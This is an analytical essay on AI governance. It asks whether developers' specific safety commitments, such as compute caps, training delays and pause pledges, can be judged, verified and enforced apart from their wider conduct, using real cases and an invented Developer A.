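# Bundling or separating AI safety commitments from a developer's wider conduct

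## What it means to judge one commitment on its own

On 18 November 2026, a group of academics and technologists declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, "not a safe AI company" (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). Twelve days later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on better models (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Can anyone judge those steps apart from the group's verdict?

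The question of whether to judge a commitment on its own comes up whenever an AI developer makes a specific promise while being criticised for its other behaviour. It also comes up when a developer is praised, though fewer people notice, because a well-liked company can get credit for a promise that nobody has read closely. Some people think a promise is worth only as much as the company that makes it, while others think a good limit is good whoever accepts it. Both views have some merit, and much of the disagreement arises because "on its own" covers several questions with different answers.

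### The terms

A narrow commitment is a promise about one defined action or quantity, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. In the same weeks, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another (Business Standard, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Developers would agree on limits, stated partly in perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text), and would not cross them until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. A narrow commitment can also set a minimum. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls for developers to give a quarter of their computing power to safety once models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests. The strongest public model that ptd cited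 scored 169.

A developer's wider conduct is everything it does apart from the commitment being judged, including lobbying, product safety, incident reporting and keeping its other promises. Bundling means making the judgement, terms or enforcement of one commitment depend on that conduct or on other issues. Separating means judging the commitment, setting its terms and enforcing it independently of them.

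Many of the narrow commitments under discussion concern compute, the computing work that AI chips do. Developers use several makes of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the output of one Nvidia H100. Compute appeals to people who draft limits because outsiders may be able to measure it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its allocation among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future.

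Capabilities research is work that makes AI models more capable: experiments, training, and the internal use of models for either. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any compute that improves capabilities, even when the same work also helps safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting all of a company's work would be a perfectly simple definition, but they reject it because it would leave developers no uncounted compute for safety research or for serving outside users. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than exempt useful capabilities work from the limit.

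*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay the time at which developers reach AI of a given capability. The term spread in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing, which means choosing a speed, from a pause, which stops progress and later restarts it. He also complains, fairly, that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice. It is reasonably clear, though, that a developer is not pacing if it finishes a model and then holds back the public release, because capabilities inside the company keep growing at the old rate (ChinaTalk, *If US AI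 slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*).

A commitment can have a condition attached without being bundled. Lifland distinguishes unconditional pacing, such as a fixed 10% cap on research compute, from conditional pacing, which starts or stops depending on a risk assessment or a capability threshold. Such a threshold concerns the same danger as the cap. The cap becomes bundled when it depends on something other than that danger, such as whether a state repeals its AI law.

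### Developer A

Developer A is an invented company with the computing power of 1,000,000 H100 chips. It uses 64% of that power for capabilities research and promises to reduce that share to below 20%. The percentages come from two hypothetical allocations by Dean and Larsen, one without pacing and one with it.

| Use of compute (H100-equivalents) | Today | After a reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 640,000 | 190,000 |
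| Customer use that feeds back into training | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Other customer use | 190,000 | 510,000 |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 |

To keep its promise with its present fleet, Developer A has to move more than 440,000 H100-equivalents out of capabilities research. That is a large shift, but the figure is ordinary among proposals. According to ptd, compute-based plans often call for a research share below 20%.

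Critics of Developer A also dislike that it lobbies against a bill that would require outside audits of AI developers, and that it reported a safety incident late. Neither is part of the promise, but both could be relevant to it. The bill might give outsiders the power to inspect the compute records. The late report was a lapse in self-reporting, and a compute figure also relies on self-reporting until somebody audits it.

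### Where bundling happens

People bundle safety commitments with a developer's wider conduct when they judge the developer, when they write an agreement, and when they check or enforce one. They can choose to bundle at one of these stages and not at another.

The November statement is a bundled judgement, a single verdict on a whole company. Mint reported in *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* that the statement's supporters had several kinds of conduct in mind, including a weakened safety policy and lobbying over state bills. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi instead assessed Amodei's proposals one at a time. He called the promise of embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's) an excellent commitment, but concluded that the developers had not delivered the full access. A critic who dismisses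 Developer A's cap because of the lobbying is bundling, while an analyst who reads only the compute records is separating.

In an agreement, bundling means that the parties must accept several things together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sketches a law with five elements: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Congress could pass all five at once or any one alone. Policymakers in Washington are also debating whether a federal AI law should stop states from making their own rules, which would combine safety provisions with a quite different kind of issue. Scholars of international relations use the term "issue linkage" for putting different issues into one negotiation or threat, so that movement on one depends on movement on another. A government could link issues in this way by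 offering Developer A a permit for a new data centre in return for both the cap and an end to the lobbying.

It is harder to check one commitment on its own than to judge it on its own. Lifland argues that a developer could get round almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Checking either a cap on research compute or a waiting period for new models therefore requires an account of what all the developer's chips are doing. He proposes verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a developer regularly reports how it uses its compute and an outside auditor checks the report. The same report can be used to check both promises, even if each is judged separately. Regulators can then penalize each breach separately, or they can let a breach of one promise trigger consequences for the others. Lenders do the latter with cross-default clauses,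 under which a borrower who defaults on one loan is in default on the rest.

When someone calls commitments bundled, it matters whether they mean the terms or the enforcement, because one can be bundled while the other is separate. Suppose Developer A signs an agreement that contains only the cap, but the regulator may suspend the developer's data-centre permit for any safety lapse, including a late incident report. The terms are separate and the enforcement is bundled. Now suppose Developer A has to accept the cap, an audit and an incident-reporting duty as one package, but each has its own inspector and its own fine. A late report then leads to a fine and leaves the cap in force, so the terms are bundled and the enforcement is separate. In both cases an outside analyst can still assess the cap alone.

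An argument for separating commitments in one setting therefore does little to support separating them in another. A negotiator may need a package because Developer A will not accept the cap without getting something in return. This bargaining constraint gives the analyst no reason to rate the cap lower.

### Four questions inside one

"Can the commitment be assessed apart from the developer's wider conduct?" breaks up into four questions:

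1. Is the promise clear?
2. Will the developer keep it?
3. Does keeping it reduce risk?
4. Does it justify trust in anything else the developer does?

Whether a promise is clear depends on its wording and hardly at all on the developer's wider conduct. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they wrote that they "believe" each company "should" put certain controls in place. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, a former government negotiator objected that nobody can falsify either word. This objection applies to every signatory, whatever its wider conduct.

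Developer A's promise is better because it includes a number, but the table shows that it is still ambiguous. Dean and Larsen count customer use that feeds back into training towards the capabilities total. On that count, Developer A starts at 66% and the reallocation brings it to exactly 20%, which breaks the promise to go under 20%. If that customer use is left out, the same allocation comes to 19% and Developer A keeps its promise. A reader can spot and fix this ambiguity without knowing about the lobbying.

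A developer's wider conduct matters more when the question is whether it will keep its word, and more still when that is hard to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, asked how anyone outside Anthropic could know that its training delay had happened, since no outsider saw the original date and none will see training begin. The blogger still believed that Anthropic had moved something, because it had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This reasoning is sensible, because without an inspector observers rely on incentives and reputation. A late incident report then becomes evidence about whether the developer is keeping to a compute cap, though it matters less if an auditor can read the logs.

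A promise may achieve little even if the developer keeps it in full. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticized the 14-day wait on these grounds. He assumed that six more generations of models would follow once AI systems begin to improve themselves in earnest, an assumption he considered optimistic. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days. His complaint would still apply if Anthropic observed every wait, just as the worry about invisible dates would still apply if the wait were 90 days long.

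Larger limits raise their own doubts. In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway phase in which AI speeds up AI research) by a year. They expect that a year alone would not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to build something more durable. Lifland adds that if developers only postpone training runs and keep researching methods, unused improvements accumulate and may arrive in a burst later.

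Whether Developer A's cap reduces risk depends partly on facts outside the promise. The cap limits capabilities research to a share of the fleet, so the number of chips allowed rises as the fleet grows. If the fleet grows to 3,200,000 H100-equivalents, 20% of it is 640,000, as much as Developer A uses for capabilities research today. The effect also depends on where the freed chips go. An analyst therefore has to look at the fleet's growth and the use of the freed chips, but can ignore the developer's lobbying unless it changes what happens to the chips or to the rules around them. Looking at this conduct to find out what the cap does is different from rating the promise lower because the company behaves badly elsewhere.

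Whether to trust a developer in anything else is the one question that nobody can answer from the commitment alone, because it concerns the developer's wider conduct. Both sides of the November dispute judged Anthropic as a whole from particular decisions it had made. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that this record validated its overall strategy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the statement, argued that a company cannot convincingly present itself as safe while it weakens earlier commitments, as Exame reported in *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Either could be right about the company, but that would not settle whether a 14-day wait is clear, whether Anthropic will observe it, or how much danger it removes.

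## What a commitment says and what would break it

Developer A's 20% cap fits in one line, and from that line alone nobody could name the day on which Developer A had broken it. To do so, a reader would have to find these parts in the text:

- the quantity or act that the promise limits
- the scope, meaning which work, models and machines count
- the dates on which the promise starts and ends
- the trigger, if the promise applies only once something has happened
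- the exit clause, which lets the developer suspend, revise or end the promise
- who decides whether the developer has kept it
- what a breach costs

Developer A has given a quantity and little else. The gaps matter because the developer is usually the one who fills them in later. Without a start date, Developer A can stay at 64% for two years and insist that it is still working toward its target. To judge that assurance, people have to ask whether Developer A tends to delay, which makes its late incident report relevant again. If the text gives 1 January 2027 as the start date, an outsider can check the commitment using only the compute records. People can therefore assess a commitment on its own only if its text specifies each part. Where a part is missing, they have to guess what the developer will do, and the best evidence is its other behaviour.

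It is easy to miss that Developer A's share of compute has to be measured over some period. If the period is a year, Developer A could spend 64% of its compute on capabilities research in one quarter and 5% in each of the other three. The average would be 19.75%, so Developer A would keep its promise and still get a full quarter of research at today's rate, which a monthly limit would rule out.

An exact threshold does not help much if it is unclear which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI, the maker of Grok, adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group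 that tracks such policies, replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act for their users. She may well be right, but xAI could have avoided the dispute by listing the models the rule covered.

Triggers cause similar trouble. Google promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities", then disagreed with Gallagher's group over whether a particular update had done so. A trigger is hardest to check when it is the developer's own belief. Amodei wrote that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei expects that he would notice and then stop. To show that Anthropic had broken this promise, outsiders would need evidence of what its leaders believed, such as a memo.

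### Real commitments, part by part

| Commitment | What it limits | When it applies | Way out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: compute for alignment | A minimum of 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 | Over four years | None stated | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026: pause pledge | Development without the required safeguards | Once a model reaches a capability threshold | The board may amend the policy | Anthropic |
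| Anthropic, November 2026: training delay | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, "from November to January" | Ends when Anthropic is satisfied | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, November 2026: waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to make future models more capable | 14 days after training | Anthropic calls it an experiment | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, November 2026: limits on superintelligence | How smart AI becomes relative to people | No date or threshold | None stated | Nobody named |

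The table has no column for the cost of a breach because neither company attached a penalty to any of these promises.

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything near 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or a small amount at first and most of it in the fourth year.

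Those readings differ fourfold. If Developer A made the same pledge with its 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth in every year would mean 200,000 chips working on alignment throughout, while 5% a year would mean 50,000. The words "to date" also fix the base at the compute secured when the pledge was made. If Developer A's fleet then grew tenfold, 200,000 chips would be 2% of it.

If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke its promise as most people understood it. On the back-loaded reading, it had until the middle of 2027 to deliver, so nobody could have called the promise broken when the team closed. An annual figure, published in advance, would have settled within a year whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

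A commitment with a fixed base and a yearly figure would still leave open which compute to count. Anthropic has said that in a sample week in July 2026, safety received 6% of the compute used for AI research and development, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It also said safety received 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research and development. Both figures can be accurate, so a developer that had promised 10% could cite the second to claim it had kept its promise.

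### The pledge that Anthropic removed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, committed the company to putting specified safeguards in place or pausing if a model reached a given level of dangerous capability. Gallagher calls the policy the strongest safety commitment that any frontier developer had made. As written, it had more of the parts of a commitment than most do: an act, a trigger, and a condition for ending the pause.

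The commitment's weakness was that Anthropic judged its own compliance and faced no penalty for a breach beyond harm to its reputation, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out in May 2025. In the 2023 text, Anthropic had also promised to define its fourth tier of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-tier protections, its policy at the time set capability thresholds for the fourth tier but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the original had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

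The spokesperson also disputed that Anthropic could update the policy at any time. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer had to propose a change, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. That procedure leaves a record, but it did not limit what the board could change, and everyone involved belonged to the company or its governance.

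In February 2026 Anthropic used this power to drop its commitment to pause whenever the safeguards were missing, in version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

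Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave another reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old framework put heavy pressure on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the opposite finding would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. His point is a reason to doubt that a sharper trigger always makes a better promise, since the more a finding would cost a company, the more the company wants to avoid it. But it is at least as strong a reason not to let the company make the finding, because an outside tester would not lose revenue by reporting that a model had crossed the line.

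Removing the pledge did not breach the text, which allowed amendments, but people who had relied on the pledge still lost it. An analyst should therefore read an unlimited power to amend as an exit clause. Developer A could keep some flexibility and still give its cap some force by promising six months' public notice of any change and exempting models already in training from the new terms. Some flexibility is reasonable. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to write the best standards into law, and a developer drafting its own rules faces the same problem.

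### The steps of November 2026

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had moved pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January because it wanted better security and alignment before training its next generation of models. Part of this delay had already happened when Amodei announced it. His claim about November is therefore a report, which can be false but which Anthropic can no longer break. Anthropic could still break its promise to wait until January by starting in December.

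The dates are loose. A move from November to January could be as short as 32 days (30 November to 1 January) or as long as 91 (1 November to 31 January). Amodei's minimum of six weeks rules out the shorter end of that range, but the delay could still be anything from six weeks to thirteen. Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. This clause can only lengthen the wait, which is to Anthropic's credit, but Anthropic decides what counts as enough progress.

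The 14-day wait is better specified. It has a length, a trigger (Anthropic has trained a model that "advances the frontier", in the words Lotz quotes) and a scope. A developer that copied the rule would still have to say which stage of training starts the 14 days, since engineers can use an early version of a model before they have finished the final one. It would also have to say how the rule applies to research that helps both safety and capabilities. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety research, so such a project could go ahead on day one, but under Dean and Larsen's definition of capabilities research it would have to wait.

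Outsiders cannot check any of this. The blogger at Tech Trenches, who had complained that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, complained similarly about the 14 days. Amodei's essay does not provide for anyone to check the wait, to log which computing jobs used the new model, or to publish such a log. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned all along to spend these weeks on the later stages of training. In that case, every date could be true and the delay could still have had no effect on Anthropic's work. Proof of the original start date would not resolve this doubt, because it would not show what Anthropic's chips would otherwise have been doing.

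According to Global News, part of Anthropic's answer came from Amodei, who said the delay had allowed the company to move more staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These details make it less likely that the delay was a sham, although a company could fix the same issues without delaying anything.

It also offers outside access. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment of its models and safety practices by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge where safety work ends and capabilities work begins. This is the more useful answer, but so far it is mostly about the future. Tech Trenches says METR was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR could have seen a training schedule in that time, but it left too early to confirm that no training run took place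 in November. It also left a month before Amodei announced the 14-day rule.

Amodei concedes part of the point when he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Tech Trenches treats this as an admission that defeats the 14-day rule. That seems harsh, because Amodei presents the rule as a first step towards a law. For now, though, an outsider who believes in the 14 days is relying on Anthropic's honesty. Developer A could easily do better by lodging its dated training schedule with an auditor before announcing a delay.

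OpenAI published its statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed it, and Altman wrote on X that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. As Tech Trenches notes, the statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. It also doesn't specify a unit for the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed limits stated partly in perplexity, which is measurable but does not compare a model with people. Critics can quote the statement back at OpenAI later, but they cannot identify anything OpenAI could do next month that would break it.

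### Promises that depend on rivals

An obvious remedy for Kaplan's complaint about competitors is to promise restraint only if they do the same. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June 2026, applied only if every rival joined in. The blogger dismissed it as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would never join.

The arithmetic supports some of that scorn. A pledge that requires every rival to comply gives each rival a veto. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each 80% likely to comply, and that they decide independently. The chance that all five comply is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the pledge required only four of the five, the chance would rise to about 74%. Real rivals watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a single refusal could lead the others to refuse too.

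Conditional pledges can also deadlock. If Developer A promises to go below 20% once Developer B has done so, and Developer B promises the same about Developer A, both can stay at 64% indefinitely without breaking their promises. A common start date that takes effect once named companies have signed avoids this. Even then, nobody can tell whether Developer A is in breach without knowing what Developer B is doing. The change to the RSP has a worse version of this problem, because a reader would have to know how far Anthropic's unreleased models are ahead of everyone else's.

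A unilateral promise is much easier to check, but the developer gives up more by keeping it. Amodei stressed that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. The disadvantage of acting alone may also explain why Anthropic is waiting only 14 days, while Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90.

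Amodei calls his case for moving first the Race to the Top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is largely his own experience, but rivals have visibly followed at least once. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, though thezvi finds that neither company has delivered it in full. The pause pledge, by contrast, failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, Gallagher concludes.

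The two kinds differ less in practice than in wording. Anthropic's pause pledge was worded as unilateral, but Anthropic withdrew it when rivals did not hold back, so in practice it had always carried an unstated condition. A developer that would abandon its cap under competitive pressure would do better to say so at the start and to name the competitor and the measurement that would release it. Conversely, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interpreted Anthropic as telling investors in October that it would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but that the rest of pacing had to cover the whole industry. A month later, Anthropic announced the 14-day wait without asking anyone to match it. Either its position had changed, or it considered 14 days too short to count as pacing.

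### Where the developer makes the promise

The consequences of breaking a commitment depend partly on which document contains it. If Developer A announces its cap in a blog post and then ignores it, it mostly risks embarrassment. That risk is greater if employees are willing to talk, and another commenter under StanislavKrym's post expected that somebody inside Anthropic would expose a fake delay. Anthropic runs an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations, but it describes the channel as covering commitments under the RSP, so it is unclear whether the channel covers the steps in Amodei's essay.

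California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some promises legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also prohibits them from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or comply with the framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. If Developer A wrote its cap into this framework, exceeding the cap would be a violation.

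That gives developers a reason to keep their boldest promises out of the document that the law enforces. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic states openly that this framework is meant to comply with SB 53 and that the RSP remains voluntary. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. The pause pledge was never in the framework, so Anthropic could drop it two months later without affecting its legal duties. One defence of this arrangement is that a developer might stop writing down its aspirations if it had to put all of them into a binding document. But the arrangement also means that readers have to check which of the two documents a promise appears in.

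The penalties are also small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, so the maximum penalty for a violation equals about 16 minutes of its revenue. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Securities law is a stronger deterrent. Before a company sells shares to the US public, it files a registration statement, the S-1, which contains its prospectus. Buyers can sue over a materially false statement in it without proving intent to deceive, and they can claim their losses up to the offering price of the shares. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its offering, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

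Anthropic disclosed a training delay in this kind of document five weeks before Amodei's essay. It wrote in the risk factors of its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model to strengthen its safeguards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported at the time that the delay was more than a month, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gave the same length and reason on the day the shares began trading. Tech Trenches treats this as the delay that Amodei later described. It probably is, since the stage of training, the rough length and the concern about weights all match. But the prospectus wording does not establish everything in the essay, and the press accounts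 of the filing mention neither the six-week minimum nor the aim of better alignment.

The legal risk attached to the filing persuaded the blogger at Tech Trenches that Anthropic had moved something, but it does less to support the promises. Securities law punishes a company for misstating a fact or an intention, and a company that honestly intends to wait 14 days and later changes its mind has not necessarily misstated anything. The law also depends on investors' losses. If Anthropic had invented the delay and was training on schedule, a court would have to find that the lie had cost buyers money. Some shareholders might feel cheated, but others would be pleased that the next model was coming sooner. The share price offers little guidance. It rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that same day because the index provider MSCI was adding it.

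Amodei's essay also carries some legal risk. Investors in a publicly traded company can sue over false statements it makes anywhere, including in a chief executive's blog post, but they must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Anthropic had been listed for eleven days when the essay came out. For Developer A, which is not listed, the best available option is to put the cap in its SB 53 framework, with a monthly limit and a start date, and in a contract with an outside auditor that Developer A cannot cancel on its own.

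## What a developer's record says about its next promise

Suppose Developer A adds a monthly limit and a start date to its cap but has not yet hired an auditor. Anyone judging whether it will stay under 20% has to go by what it has done before. Suppose also that it once promised to publish safety test results with every new model, then released one without them to get ahead of a rival. Its critics say a company that breaks one promise will break the next. Its defenders reply that test results have nothing to do with compute. Both sides are making a claim about how often two kinds of behaviour go together. We can work out what each claim implies using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

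### One broken promise

All the rates in this example are invented. Start with a 60% chance that Developer A will keep its cap. Assume that 30% of developers that keep such a cap have broken some other promise, compared with 60% of developers that break it. Out of 100 developers in Developer A's position, 60 would keep the cap, and 18 of those would have broken another promise. The other 40 would break the cap, and 24 of those would have broken another promise. That makes 42 developers with a record like Developer A's, and 18 of them keep the cap:

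P(keeps the cap | broke another promise) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

The critics are right that the broken promise matters, since it lowers the estimate by 17 points, but it doesn't come close to showing that Developer A will break the cap.

The size of the drop depends on the ratio between the two rates. Here keepers are half as likely as breakers to have the bad record, so the odds halve, from 3:2 in favour to 3:4. If the same share of both groups had broken another promise, whether 60% or 5%, the estimate would stay at 60%. This is easy to forget when the conduct is unpleasant. Developer A lobbies against a bill that would require outside audits, but if developers that keep their caps lobby against such bills as often as developers that break them, the lobbying is no evidence about the cap. A developer planning to cheat may have more to fear from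 an audit, which would be a reason to think the two rates differ, but anyone who makes that argument should have some idea by how much.

Some conduct is too common to distinguish one developer from another. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. That is a good reason to start with a lower estimate of how likely each of the four is to keep its next promise, but it doesn't help identify which is most likely to do so.

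Suppose Developer A hires an auditor who passes 95% of developers that keep their caps and 20% of those that break them. If Developer A passes, the estimated chance that it keeps its cap rises from 43% to 78%. For someone who knew nothing about its record, a pass would raise the estimate from 60% to 88%. Of the 100 developers, 58 have broken no other promise and 42 of those keep the cap, so the estimate for a developer with a clean record is 72% before an audit and 93% after a pass. A stricter auditor might pass only 2% of developers that break their caps.

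| Evidence about the cap (invented rates) | Record unknown | No other broken promise | One other broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 60% | 72% | 43% |
| Passes an audit that 20% of broken caps also pass | 88% | 93% | 78% |
| Passes an audit that 2% of broken caps also pass | 99% | 99% | 97% |

Learning of the broken promise lowers the estimate by 17 points when nobody checks the cap, by about 10 points with the weaker audit, and by little more than 1 point with the stricter one. If Developer A failed the weaker audit, the estimate would fall to 4%, and even with a clean record it would fall to 14%. The better the checking, the less the record helps in judging whether Developer A is keeping its cap. People who distrust Developer A therefore have the most reason to demand a strict audit, and less reason to dismiss a cap that comes with one.

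The calculation assumes that Developer A is no better than other developers at fooling auditors. That is reasonable if Developer A openly released a model without test results. If it had forged the results instead, its broken caps might get past the weaker auditor 60% of the time, and a pass would raise the estimate only from 43% to 54%. So a history of deceit still matters after an audit, because it affects how far to trust the audit. An audit also cannot show whether Developer A will use an exit clause next year, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause pledge.

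### How companies have kept earlier commitments

Nobody has measured these rates for real developers. Doing so would require many developers, a list of clear promises, and a way to find out which ones each developer kept. The closest attempt covers eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House, most of them in 2023. The commitments ranged from red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws) to marking AI-generated media.

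Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the text of these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, two of the researchers separately looked for proof in material the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% and settled the others with the rest of the team.

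The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%. Scores varied even more between commitments than between companies. The average was 92% for watermarking and recording the origin of media, but 17% for securing model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored nothing. (The paper's detailed table implies 23% for weights, because it gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it none.)

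The 53% figure can understate or overstate the share of promises that companies kept. A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security, for example, may prefer not to describe it. Overstatement is just as likely. Most companies got full marks on watermarking, but many of them make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did something that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

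Even so, the scores give some idea of whether companies are consistent. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Companies that signed in the first round scored 69% on average, against 45% for the second. This pattern suggests a general difference between companies, but scores also varied within companies. Anthropic scored 100% on red-teaming and 0% on helping with society's greatest challenges, while Microsoft, which came fourth overall, scored 33% on red-teaming. A rough calculation from the paper's 128 company-by-commitment scores attributes about a third of the variation to the company, about a third to the commitment, and the rest to particular combinations of the two. Some of that last third is noise, since a score can rest on as few as two indicators.

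It therefore helps to know which company made a promise, and about as much to know what it promised. Even the third attributed to the company may overstate how far good conduct carries over, because a company that publishes a lot about itself will score well on everything.

The promises made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are easier to check because they required a published document by a set date. Sixteen companies said they would publish a framework for managing severe risks by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), the group for which Gallagher writes, found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, counts four of those ten as having partly complied and six as having fallen short. More companies signed later, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness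 in China* reports that eight of twenty had not published a framework.

Meta was among the ten, although it scored above average on the White House commitments. Anthropic did well on both. Neither result shows whether a company then does what its framework requires. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether companies had kept them. This makes it hard to compile a reliable record of broken promises.

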